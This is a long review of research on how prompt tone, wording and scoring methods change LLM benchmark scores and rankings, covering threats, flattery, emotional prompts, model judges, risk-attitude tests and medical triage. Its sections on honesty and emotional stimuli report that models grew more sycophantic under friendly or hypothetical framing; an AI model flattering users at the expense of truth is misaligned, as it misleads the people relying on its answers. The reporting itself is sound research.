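The p-values come from a paired t-test over runs. For each of the $R$ runs, the researchers subtract the accuracy under one tone from the accuracy under the other. If $\bar d$ is the average of these differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation, the test calculates

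$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{R}}$$

A large $t$ means that the difference is about the same in every run, but the difference might not appear on other questions.

Suppose a threat corrects 18 of a model's answers to 570 questions and makes 10 others wrong, and the model's answers to each version of the prompt are the same in all ten runs. Accuracy then rises by 1.4 percentage points every time, so $s_d$ is 0 and $t$ is infinite. But the only evidence that threats help is that the 28 changed answers split 18 to 10. If threats were as likely to make an answer wrong as to correct one, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. This second calculation is McNemar's test, which compares questions instead of runs and counts only those whose result changed.

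The two calculations address different parts of the uncertainty. For $N$ questions,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NR}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{question}}$ measures how much the effect of tone varies between questions, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the result for a single question varies between runs. The t-test over runs accounts only for the second term. Extra runs shrink that term towards 0 but don't change the first. In the example, the second term is 0, but the standard error of the 1.4-point difference is still about 0.9 points because of the first term.

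Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, came close to this extreme in the 50-question test. Its scores did not vary between runs, and it got 84% right with no prefix and 92% with very rude prefixes, a difference of four questions. Even if the rude prefixes corrected four answers and made none wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

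### Threats and flattery

For their larger test, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added two tones, threatening and flattering. One threatening prefix was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The flattering prefixes told the model that it was never wrong. The gap between the best and worst of the seven tones ranged from 1.3 to 12.5 points, depending on the model, but the two new tones accounted for much of the larger gaps.

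| Spread in percentage points | Very polite, polite, neutral | With rude and very rude added | With threats and flattery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.1 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 6.0 | 12.5 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, while flattery lowered it to 78.1%. Flash Lite's accuracy fell more with flattery, from 70.9% to 60.5%, than with threats, which lowered it to 64.2%. The insults in the very rude prefixes also lowered accuracy, by 3.9 points for Flash Lite and 4.4 points for GPT-5-nano.

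Because Flash Lite gave nearly the same answers in every run, Dobariya and Kumar had to test its results across questions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the losses from flattery, threats and extreme rudeness remained significant, but the small gains from polite, very polite and mildly rude prefixes did not. They tested the other three models across runs. GPT-5-nano's loss under threats amounts to 63 questions, far too many to attribute to the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 1.3 points under threats, a net gain of only seven or eight questions, so the p-value of 0.004 is weak evidence that threats would help it on a different set of questions.

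Dobariya and Kumar also report that tone had a significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39 of the 57 subjects. The differences were 18 to 23 points in the most sensitive subjects, such as professional law and formal logic. Each subject had ten questions, so a difference of that size is about two questions. They acknowledge that ten questions are too few to generalize from.

It is unclear why threats and flattery would lower accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone steers a model into different modes of reasoning, and that a threat diverts effort to safety checks, but they call this speculative. Their evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones, which could have other causes. Another possibility is that some replies objected to the threat and gave no answer letter, which the scoring program would have marked as wrong. The flattering prefixes were also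 much longer than "Please answer the following question", so length may have contributed.

### A test across questions

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used a design better suited to measuring the effect of tone. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects in three tones: neutral, very polite and very rude. They averaged ten runs of each question, then calculated confidence intervals from the variation between questions.

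Six subjects, three models and three pairs of tones make 54 comparisons. Four were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. With the very rude prefix, GPT-4o mini lost 3.1 points and Llama lost 3.2 points in philosophy compared with neutral, and Llama lost 1.9 points in law. GPT-4o mini also lost 2.1 points in philosophy when the questions were very polite. Gemini had no significant differences. The intervals printed for the four significant results are centred on the differences, but a few others are not, presumably because of typing errors.

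Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects of tone fade when subjects are combined. The effects do shrink for most models, but Llama's results do not fit well. On all three humanities subjects together, the very rude prefix lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.1. This is some of the best evidence that an insult can slightly lower accuracy, because it accounts for the choice of questions. But it concerns only one insult, "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and others might have a different effect.

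### Tone when the model can reason

Cai and colleagues borrowed the instruction to answer with only a letter. The first token of the reply is then the answer, and the model can't catch a mistake by writing out its reasoning. Most people who ask an assistant a hard question let it explain, so the test differs from ordinary use.

Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, repeated the 570-question test with an instruction to reason step by step. For GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite, accuracy rose under every tone and the spread across the seven tones narrowed. Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate under every tone except neutral, and its spread widened. The spreads were now 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano, 1.2 for GPT-4o, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.0 for Flash Lite. Threats had lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points in the earlier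 test, but now it scored half a point higher with threats than with the neutral tone. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 10.4 before. Reasoning is a plausible cause of these changes, but the researchers had also rewritten every prefix to make the lengths similar, which may have contributed.

Another problem with the new prefixes is that the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, which contradicts the instruction to reason step by step. Flash Lite's accuracy was 3 points lower with this prefix than with the neutral one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one. In about 20 of these, it picked a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. The overall scores imply that eight other questions went from wrong to right. A split of 25 to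 8 has a p-value of about 0.005, but neutral and rude were the best and worst of seven tones, and correcting for all 21 possible pairs raises the p-value to about 0.1. If the drop in accuracy is real, the demand for a quick answer is a more likely cause than the rudeness.

Tone had a larger effect on the length of the answers, which matters to developers because they pay by the token. GPT-4o's average reply fell from 270 tokens with the neutral prefix to 223 with the rude one, as one would expect, since the rude prefix included a request for brevity. Flash Lite's replies were longer with both the rude and polite prefixes, averaging 1,222 tokens with the neutral prefix, 1,652 with the rude one and 2,195 with the polite one. The polite prefix included an instruction to evaluate the question "carefully", so here too the content of the request could explain part of the difference. Flash Lite's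 longer replies were less accurate than its neutral ones.

### Emotional sentences

Interest in emotional prompts goes back to EmotionPrompt, a 2023 technique that adds emotional sentences to a request. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a rise from 4 to 8.6 points would count as 115%.

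Later results show much smaller effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short sentence before each question to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. For fear, one such sentence was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks, and most scores stayed close to those without the sentence. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, none of the six emotions changed any of these models' scores by as much as half a point. The largest drop for GPT-OSS, which they added for that benchmark, was 1.8 points, with anger.

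Stronger emotion made little difference to accuracy on medical exam questions, which was similar under "I am afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Qwen's accuracy was also similar whether GPT-4o or four graduate students wrote the sentences. That comparison used a sample of the medical questions, 219 of which could be scored.

The effects were larger on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. An angry sentence before a question about why somebody stormed out may look like part of the story, so it is less clearly harmless than it would be before an arithmetic problem.

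Rewriting the GSM8K questions in an emotional tone lowered accuracy far more than adding an emotional sentence did. When the emotion was surprise, accuracy fell by 6.6 to 7.8 points in all four models. Such similar losses in such different models suggest that the rewriting made some of the questions faulty, as may have happened with the synonym swaps on MMLU. The emotion is a less likely cause, since putting a surprised sentence before the original questions lowered these models' accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Emotion may also not be the cause of GPT-5's loss with an emotional sentence in Brittlebench, because unrelated edits lowered its performance about as much.

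Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, using a record of which emotions had led to correct answers. On all five benchmarks they tried, it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion. That average is not hard to match, because it includes emotions that lowered the score. Users also don't have such a record.

Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, compared the effects of joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity in prompts. Positive emotions led to more accurate and less toxic answers, but also to more sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of the truth. A friendly user might get a slightly better answer to a factual question but a less candid opinion of a business plan.

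### Longer answers and other languages

Multiple-choice tests cannot show whether politeness improves an explanation. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 replies from five models to requests in English, Hindi and Spanish. The requests, such as "Explain quantum entanglement", were made with and without courtesies or insults. They scored each reply on eight automatic measures, including readability, conciseness and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

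The paper's summary says that polite prompts raise quality by up to 11%. This figure appears to reflect the tone of the earlier conversation, not of the request itself, because Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite exchange in English and 0.578 after a rude one. For the tone of the English request, plain commands averaged 0.63 across the five models, and the two polite styles averaged about 0.60 each. In Hindi, the deferential style scored best. In Spanish, all five models scored highest on blunt, challenging requests.

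None of the eight measures checks whether the explanation is correct, so a short, simple and wrong account of entanglement could score well. Several of the tools, including the readability formula, were designed for English, which makes the Hindi and Spanish scores harder to trust. The study is good evidence that tone changes the style of a reply, but it does not show which tone produces a better reply.

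### What to expect from "please"

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of polite wording better than most studies. They began 198 graduate-level science questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's accuracy differed between the two openings by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These gaps are too large to be chance, even though the researchers selected the most extreme questions. However, they ran the test at temperature 0, which can exaggerate such gaps.

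Over all the questions, the differences mostly cancelled out. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in a majority of runs was 6.6 points higher with "please" than with "I order", a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o did 4 points better with "I order", but that difference was not significant. Compared with a plain question, "please" changed the share of questions passed by at most 1.5 points in either model, whether the pass mark was 51, 90 or 100 correct runs out of 100. Removing an instruction about the format of the answer had a larger effect, lowering the share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right every time by 12 points.

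The two 570-question tests also allow a direct comparison of polite and neutral prompts:

| Polite minus neutral, in points | Letter only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +2.1 | −0.5 |

For three of the four models, the sign of the difference changed between the tests, and the eight differences average almost exactly 0. A user should therefore not expect "please" to make answers more or less accurate overall. There is no good reason to be rude either, and threats and lavish flattery are worth avoiding with small models that answer without reasoning. The tests used older or smaller models than today's best, so the newest models may show a different pattern. Tone in patients' messages needs separate treatment, because fear or hesitation can be medically informative.

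Including "please" can still change an individual answer, but nobody can predict in which direction. If removing it changes the answer, the model was probably almost evenly split between two or more answers, so the user has more reason to check the answer than to choose a particular tone.

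## Benchmark scores, model rankings and tests of behaviour

Most of the effects described so far are differences between two scores, and a score depends on the scoring program as well as on the model. If a new wording leads a model to give the right answer in an unexpected form, the program may mark it wrong. The model then looks sensitive to wording although it answered correctly both times.

### Two older ways of scoring

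Many researchers score multiple-choice questions by comparing option probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. A program reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and treats the highest as the model's choice. This works well when the prompt ends with "Answer:", but it can fail when the prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". The most probable next token is then "I", at perhaps 98%, leaving little probability for the four letters. If "A" has 0.03% and "B" has 0.02%, the program records A, even if the model would have written "I have chosen option B".

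The other common method is to let the model write an answer and then compare it with the expected one. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual program counts shared words. "Fifty years" gets an F1 score of only 0.5 when the expected answer is "50 years", because one of the two words differs. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the usual program looks for the answer inside a particular formatting command and can miss a correct answer if the model leaves the command out.

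### How much of the effect comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods produced much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to the models. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differ in the instruction, option labels and requested answer format, while the question stays the same. They ran all the models at temperature 0.

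The researchers scored the answers with the older methods where they could, and again using a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the reply, and it assessed whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when the program compared option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points. With the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation 0.5 points. The worst score under the older method is what guessing would give, and the best one matches the judge's average. The low scores therefore seem to come from templates after which the option probabilities revealed little about the answer Gemma-2 would write. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, under the judge. Twelve scores with that range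 would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the intended figure is probably 0.017.)

Llama 2 7B, an older model, shows the same pattern. Scoring its answers with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues tested larger and smaller models from the same family by comparing option probabilities, so some of the large spreads they found between layouts probably also came from the scoring.

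To compare rankings, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $K$ models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under two templates, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

With four models, the rank correlation is 0.8 if two neighbours in the ranking swap places, −1 if the whole order reverses, and 0 on average for two unrelated orders. The order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge reversed completely when the option labels changed from letters to numbers. The table shows the average correlation over all 66 pairs of templates.

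| Benchmark | Models compared | Older scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7 | not available | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.92 would result if 60% of the template pairs gave the same order and the rest differed by one swap of neighbouring models. On GPQA, however, the order of the four open models still changed a lot. The paper's headline correlation for GPQA under the judge is 0.90, but that includes the three commercial models, which the older scoring did not cover. Adding models that are well ahead of the others raises the correlation, because no template is likely to rank them among the weaker ones.

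Steady scores don't require a model judge. On MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two are equivalent, and its scores were as steady as the judge's.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

To check the judge, three students marked 3,600 answers. These came from 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The majority's marks agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed no better among themselves there.

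By these marks, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates barely affect correctness. But on the other 27%, or 80 of the 300 questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share of such questions was 48% on GPQA, 34% on NarrativeQA, 32% on MATH, 20% on OpenbookQA, 14% on ARC-Challenge and 12% on SimpleQA.

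These flips barely affect the average score because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them each new template gives the model a 50% chance of answering correctly, independently for each question. The number of right answers among the 140 then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6, which is 0.6 points of the total score. Gemma-2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points, and its answers flipped on 14% of the questions that the students checked. A model's average score can therefore stay almost constant even when its answers to one question in seven depend on the wording.

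Some of these flips may come from vague answers rather than different ones, because the students had instructions to mark ambiguous answers wrong. Using as many as 12 templates also raises the flip rate. Fleiss' kappa, which compares the marks under all the templates at once, does not have this problem. It was 0.81 for all the questions together and 0.67 for GPQA. For right-or-wrong marks under 12 templates, these values correspond to brittleness scores of about 17% and 30%. Romanou and colleagues found about 50% for most open models, though with harsher edits and different questions.

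Hua and colleagues therefore make a strong case that swings of 20 or 60 points between templates mostly reflect poor scoring. They do not show that individual answers are stable, and their GPQA data suggest otherwise. Their multiple-choice templates also left the questions unchanged, so the results do not establish how models handle typos or reworded questions.

### The judge's own prompt

A model judge is a language model, so the wording of its instructions may affect its choices. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two roughly equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. Over 20 trials of each, GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often rewording changes a judge's preference. The second instruction also asked the judge to work step by step, so the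 differences may not be due to wording alone.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items with a better design. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. If $J_{\text{same}}$ is the share of items on which the judge gave the same verdict to the same instruction, and $J_{\text{reworded}}$ the share on which it gave the same verdict to both instructions, the cost of rewording is

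$$\Delta J = J_{\text{reworded}} - J_{\text{same}}$$

Suppose a judge repeats its verdict 96% of the time when the instruction stays the same and 90% of the time when it is reworded. Rewording then accounts for 6 points of disagreement, and run-to-run variation accounts for the other 4. This subtraction fails for a very erratic judge, which can appear insensitive to wording because its agreement is already too low to fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

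Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times the loss on the next most affected task. In the other tasks, judges chose between two passages or two responses, or decided whether a statement was true. The researchers used a program to check that both instructions allowed the same answers and that the rewording did not reverse the question. They acknowledge that this does not prove the instructions require exactly the same judgement.

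These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had an easier task because it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched. When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, six of the seven models got almost the same scores. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them. A judge is therefore most reliable when it comes from a different company than the models under test, has the correct answer to compare with, and uses one fixed instruction that the researchers publish.

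### Why one prompt can favour one model

If a wording lowers every model's score by 3 points, the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only when a wording suits one model better than another, for example because it resembles the prompts in that model's training. The clearest example is *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), which tested 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters on 2,365 questions from the easier part of ARC. It combined four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the options, and ran all 16 configurations twice, once without worked examples and once with the same two solved examples before each question.

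Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but lost by 16.6 points with them. Llama's drop in accuracy depended on how the examples were presented. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, instead of in the same message as the question, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. The wording of the instruction also mattered, but only when the message included examples. Llama scored 88% under all four wordings without examples, but with examples in the message it scored between 75% and 78% under three wordings and 37% under the fourth.

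Across four benchmarks, 16 of the 270 pairs of models reversed their order in this way, and 15 of them included Llama 3.2 3B. The study is therefore mainly evidence that one model can react badly to one format, not that rankings are generally fragile. Li and Ni also compared the logits of the option letters, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies, and Llama might have done much better if it could have written out its answer.

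Reworded questions seem to disturb rankings less. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compares the order of 34 models on the original questions with their order on paraphrases. It uses Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. A tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of the 561 pairs among the 34 models reversed. As in Kostić and colleagues' test of synonyms, the models' average scores ranged widely, in this case from 24% to 87%. This was therefore an easier test of stability than Brittlebench's, where the order changed in 63% of cases.

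Individual answers were less steady here too. Given the original question and five paraphrases, the models on average gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The program took the most probable token as the answer, so the scoring may again have caused some of this variation. But every version of a question included the same request for a number from 1 to 4, so formatting problems are less likely than in a comparison of templates. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and people have not yet checked them, so some may have changed the meaning of the question.

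Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among the smaller models, the less accurate ones were more consistent, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The published scores suggest that some models always chose the same option number, so no paraphrase would ever change their answers. Six of the weakest models have almost identical accuracies, such as 22% on ARC-Challenge and 27% on OpenbookQA, which is what models would score if they always chose the same option number.

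### The reliability of a single configuration

Developers also use benchmarks to find out which questions a model can answer, so that they can look for gaps in its knowledge. A single prompt is much less suitable for that. Li and Ni measured how well one configuration identifies the questions that are hard for a given model. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between questions in the average mark over all configurations, and $\sigma^2$ the variance that the configuration adds to a single mark. The reliability of one configuration, $\rho_1$, and of the average over $K$ configurations, $\rho_K$, are

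$$\rho_1=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

(Here $\tau$ and $\rho$ are not the rank correlations above.) On ARC, the reliability of one configuration was at most 0.65 for every model, and 0.34 for Llama 3.2 3B. So at least 35% of the variance in single marks came from the configuration and would not reappear under another. Averaging over all 32 configurations, with and without examples, raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. By the formula, a model with a reliability of 0.65 needs an average over five configurations to reach 0.9, while one at 0.34 needs 18.

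A model's total score can be stable even when its reliability on individual questions is low. For Qwen2.5 7B, the reliability of one configuration was 0.65, yet accuracy varied by only 1.1 points across the 32 configurations.

For right-or-wrong marks, Fleiss' kappa is almost the same quantity as $\rho_1$, so we can compare this result with the human marking in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where kappa was between 0.67 and 0.79 on the individual benchmarks. Those values are higher than Li and Ni's, as we would expect if better scoring removes some of the noise, but still well below 1. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and prompts all differ, and Li and Ni's figures also include the effect of adding examples.

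### Reporting scores fairly, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to test each model with several wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues called for this in 2024 in *State of What Art?*, a large study that found significant differences in accuracy between versions of a prompt. In the same year, Polo and colleagues introduced PromptEval, a way to assess a model across many templates without running every question with every template. As Li and Ni describe it, PromptEval fits a statistical model with parameters for questions and prompts, then uses it to estimate how a language model's accuracy varies across the templates.

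A fair comparison also needs the same questions and wordings for every model, fixed before anyone sees the results. Li and Ni demonstrated this by comparing models with themselves. They split the 16 configurations at random into two sets of eight and treated a model's results on the two sets as if they came from different models. When they averaged the results with and without examples, a standard statistical comparison showed the model to be better than itself in 18.7% of the splits. This fell to 3.6% when they required a significant difference in the same direction both with and without examples.

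Comparing many models also produces some differences by chance. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, or 210 comparisons in two settings. If all the models were equally good, ordinary 95% confidence intervals would still show about ten differences. Li and Ni therefore used intervals of about 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of 2, and named a winner only if the same model won in both settings. This gave a clear winner for 221 of the 270 pairs. They later wrote four new wordings for ARC, and only one of the 93 winners on that benchmark lost its lead. Exact ranks were much less stable than these pairwise results, so it is usually safer to claim that one model beats another than that a model is in fifth place.

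Using several wordings need not take more runs than using one. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model gets about 80% of them right, so the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Suppose also that the model's overall score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If all the questions use one wording, the standard error is √(1.3² + 2²), or about 2.4 points. If each question instead uses one of ten wordings, picked at random, the test still takes 1,000 runs, but the standard error falls to √(1.3² + 2²/10), or about 1.4 points.

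One run per question cannot reveal flips, but a sample of the questions is enough for that. A reasonable plan for each model would be:

| Part of the test | Runs |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions, each in one of ten wordings | 1,000 |
| The other nine wordings for 200 of the questions | 1,800 |
| Four more repeats of those 200 questions in their first wording | 800 |
| Total | 3,600 |

Running every question five times in all ten wordings would take 50,000 runs. If an answer uses 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, this full plan would cost $500 per model, the smaller plan $36, and an ordinary test with one wording $10. Using a model to grade the answers would add to all three costs. All the models should get the same wording of the same question.

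The report should give the average accuracy with its confidence interval, the scores under the best and worst wording, the flip rate, and the disagreement between repeats. Readers also need the prompts, the scoring method, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the exact model version. Someone should check a few dozen scored answers by hand, especially under the lowest-scoring wording, because a sudden drop there may mean the scoring program failed to recognise correct answers.

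The plan also depends on ten wordings that resemble what people actually type, which a single paraphrasing model may not supply.

### Tests of honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking

Researchers also use fixed prompts to test whether a model is honest, flatters its users or takes risks. These tests often have no correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a rewording is harmless. They also tend to use few prompts. If a model seems dishonest under one wording, the cause may be a general tendency or something specific to that prompt.

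The evidence on honesty and sycophancy is thin. In 2026, participants in a training course on AI safety spent five days testing 14 models with 26 variations of prompts about honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. The results were noisy and differed between models and tests. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and changes in tone did not clearly have larger effects than typos or layout. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed the scores of almost all the models by more than repeating the same prompt did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion. The only consistent effect was that models became more sycophantic when the request was presented as hypothetical. That result needs confirmation, because the study had only seven original prompts and four runs of each variation, with many possible comparisons.

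In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully how rewording affects a test of decisions. Their prompts describe a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged, such as a healthy dog and an unframed watercolour in the rain, and ask which to deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded all 285 prompts. Two other models rejected 23 of the new versions, leaving 262, and the researchers found no change of meaning in a sample of 50. Four models then answered each remaining version four times. The table shows how often the models put the person or animal first.

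| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.6% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include 0, so the check found no reliable shift. The interval for Jev is so wide that a large effect remains possible, and Li and colleagues caution that other rewordings might matter. Detecting flips on individual prompts would take more runs, because the models often made different choices when given the same wording again. DeepSeek made the same choice in all four runs of the original wording on only about 65% of the prompts.

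The amount of reasoning affected the answers more than the wording did. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of answers that put the person or animal first fell by 7 points for DeepSeek and by 12 points for both GLM and Kimi. Leaving the reasoning setting out of a report on a model's behaviour may therefore matter more than leaving out the exact wording.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that wording has almost no effect on some current models' attitudes to risk. They offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (points in a game) and a 50% chance of winning 20. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and asked about each amount 50 times. From the answers they calculated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble. A model that chooses only by average payoff has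 a certainty equivalent of about 10, and a cautious model has a lower one.

The researchers wrote 37 versions that change the wording but not the information, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%". Another 31 versions add a sentence that should not matter, for example that a financial adviser will review the choice. They took the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents, leaving out the most unusual fifth of the versions. For the reworded versions, the difference was 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, 0.004 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.86 for Claude Opus 5. With the added sentences, it was 0.91 for Claude and practically 0 for the others. By the paper's own definition, these figures make Claude the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. Because the measure leaves out a fifth of the versions, a few wordings may have had a strong effect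 even where the difference is 0.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest the steady models calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is phrased. Older OpenAI models came closer to the average payoff when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. But calculation cannot explain every steady answer, because in some realistic scenarios models were cautious and still very steady, for example when a bad outcome meant a bridge would close. The researchers now think answers are steady whenever a scenario points to one clear rule, whether that rule is to maximize the average or to avoid a disaster. They tested this on only three scenarios of each kind.

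A model that answers consistently about one gamble may also take a different attitude to risk when the stakes are larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the average payoff was $10, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a guaranteed amount about 8% smaller.

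## Medical, legal and political questions

If a chatbot gives different advice after a patient rewords a message, the new wording may have changed something that matters medically. Doctors can help check this by reading both versions. If they give the same advice for both, the model is probably reacting to the wording itself.

### Physicians as a control

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, applied this test to triage, the decision about how much care a patient needs. Ten physicians and five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient can manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician in person, and whether the patient needs a test, scan, referral or other medical resource.

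The cases came from four sources: posts on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms; OncQA, which contains messages from invented cancer patients; short scenarios that test clinical judgement; and exam questions, many of them about skin conditions. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient more emphatic with words such as "really" and "very", or made the patient more hesitant with words such as "maybe" and "I think". When they changed the gender, the researchers left out cases in which it matters medically, such as pregnancy. They changed the tone only in AskDocs and OncQA, which contain messages from patients.

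Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer to the original counted as correct for every version. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer was scored. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AskDocs, averaged over the three questions.

| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Emphatic | Hesitant |
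|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

The physicians appear to lose 3 to 5 points, but the scoring probably explains this. On the original posts, each physician's own vote helped to decide which answer was correct. Suppose every physician has the same probability $p$ of giving the answer that most physicians would give. The expected agreement with a majority of three is then

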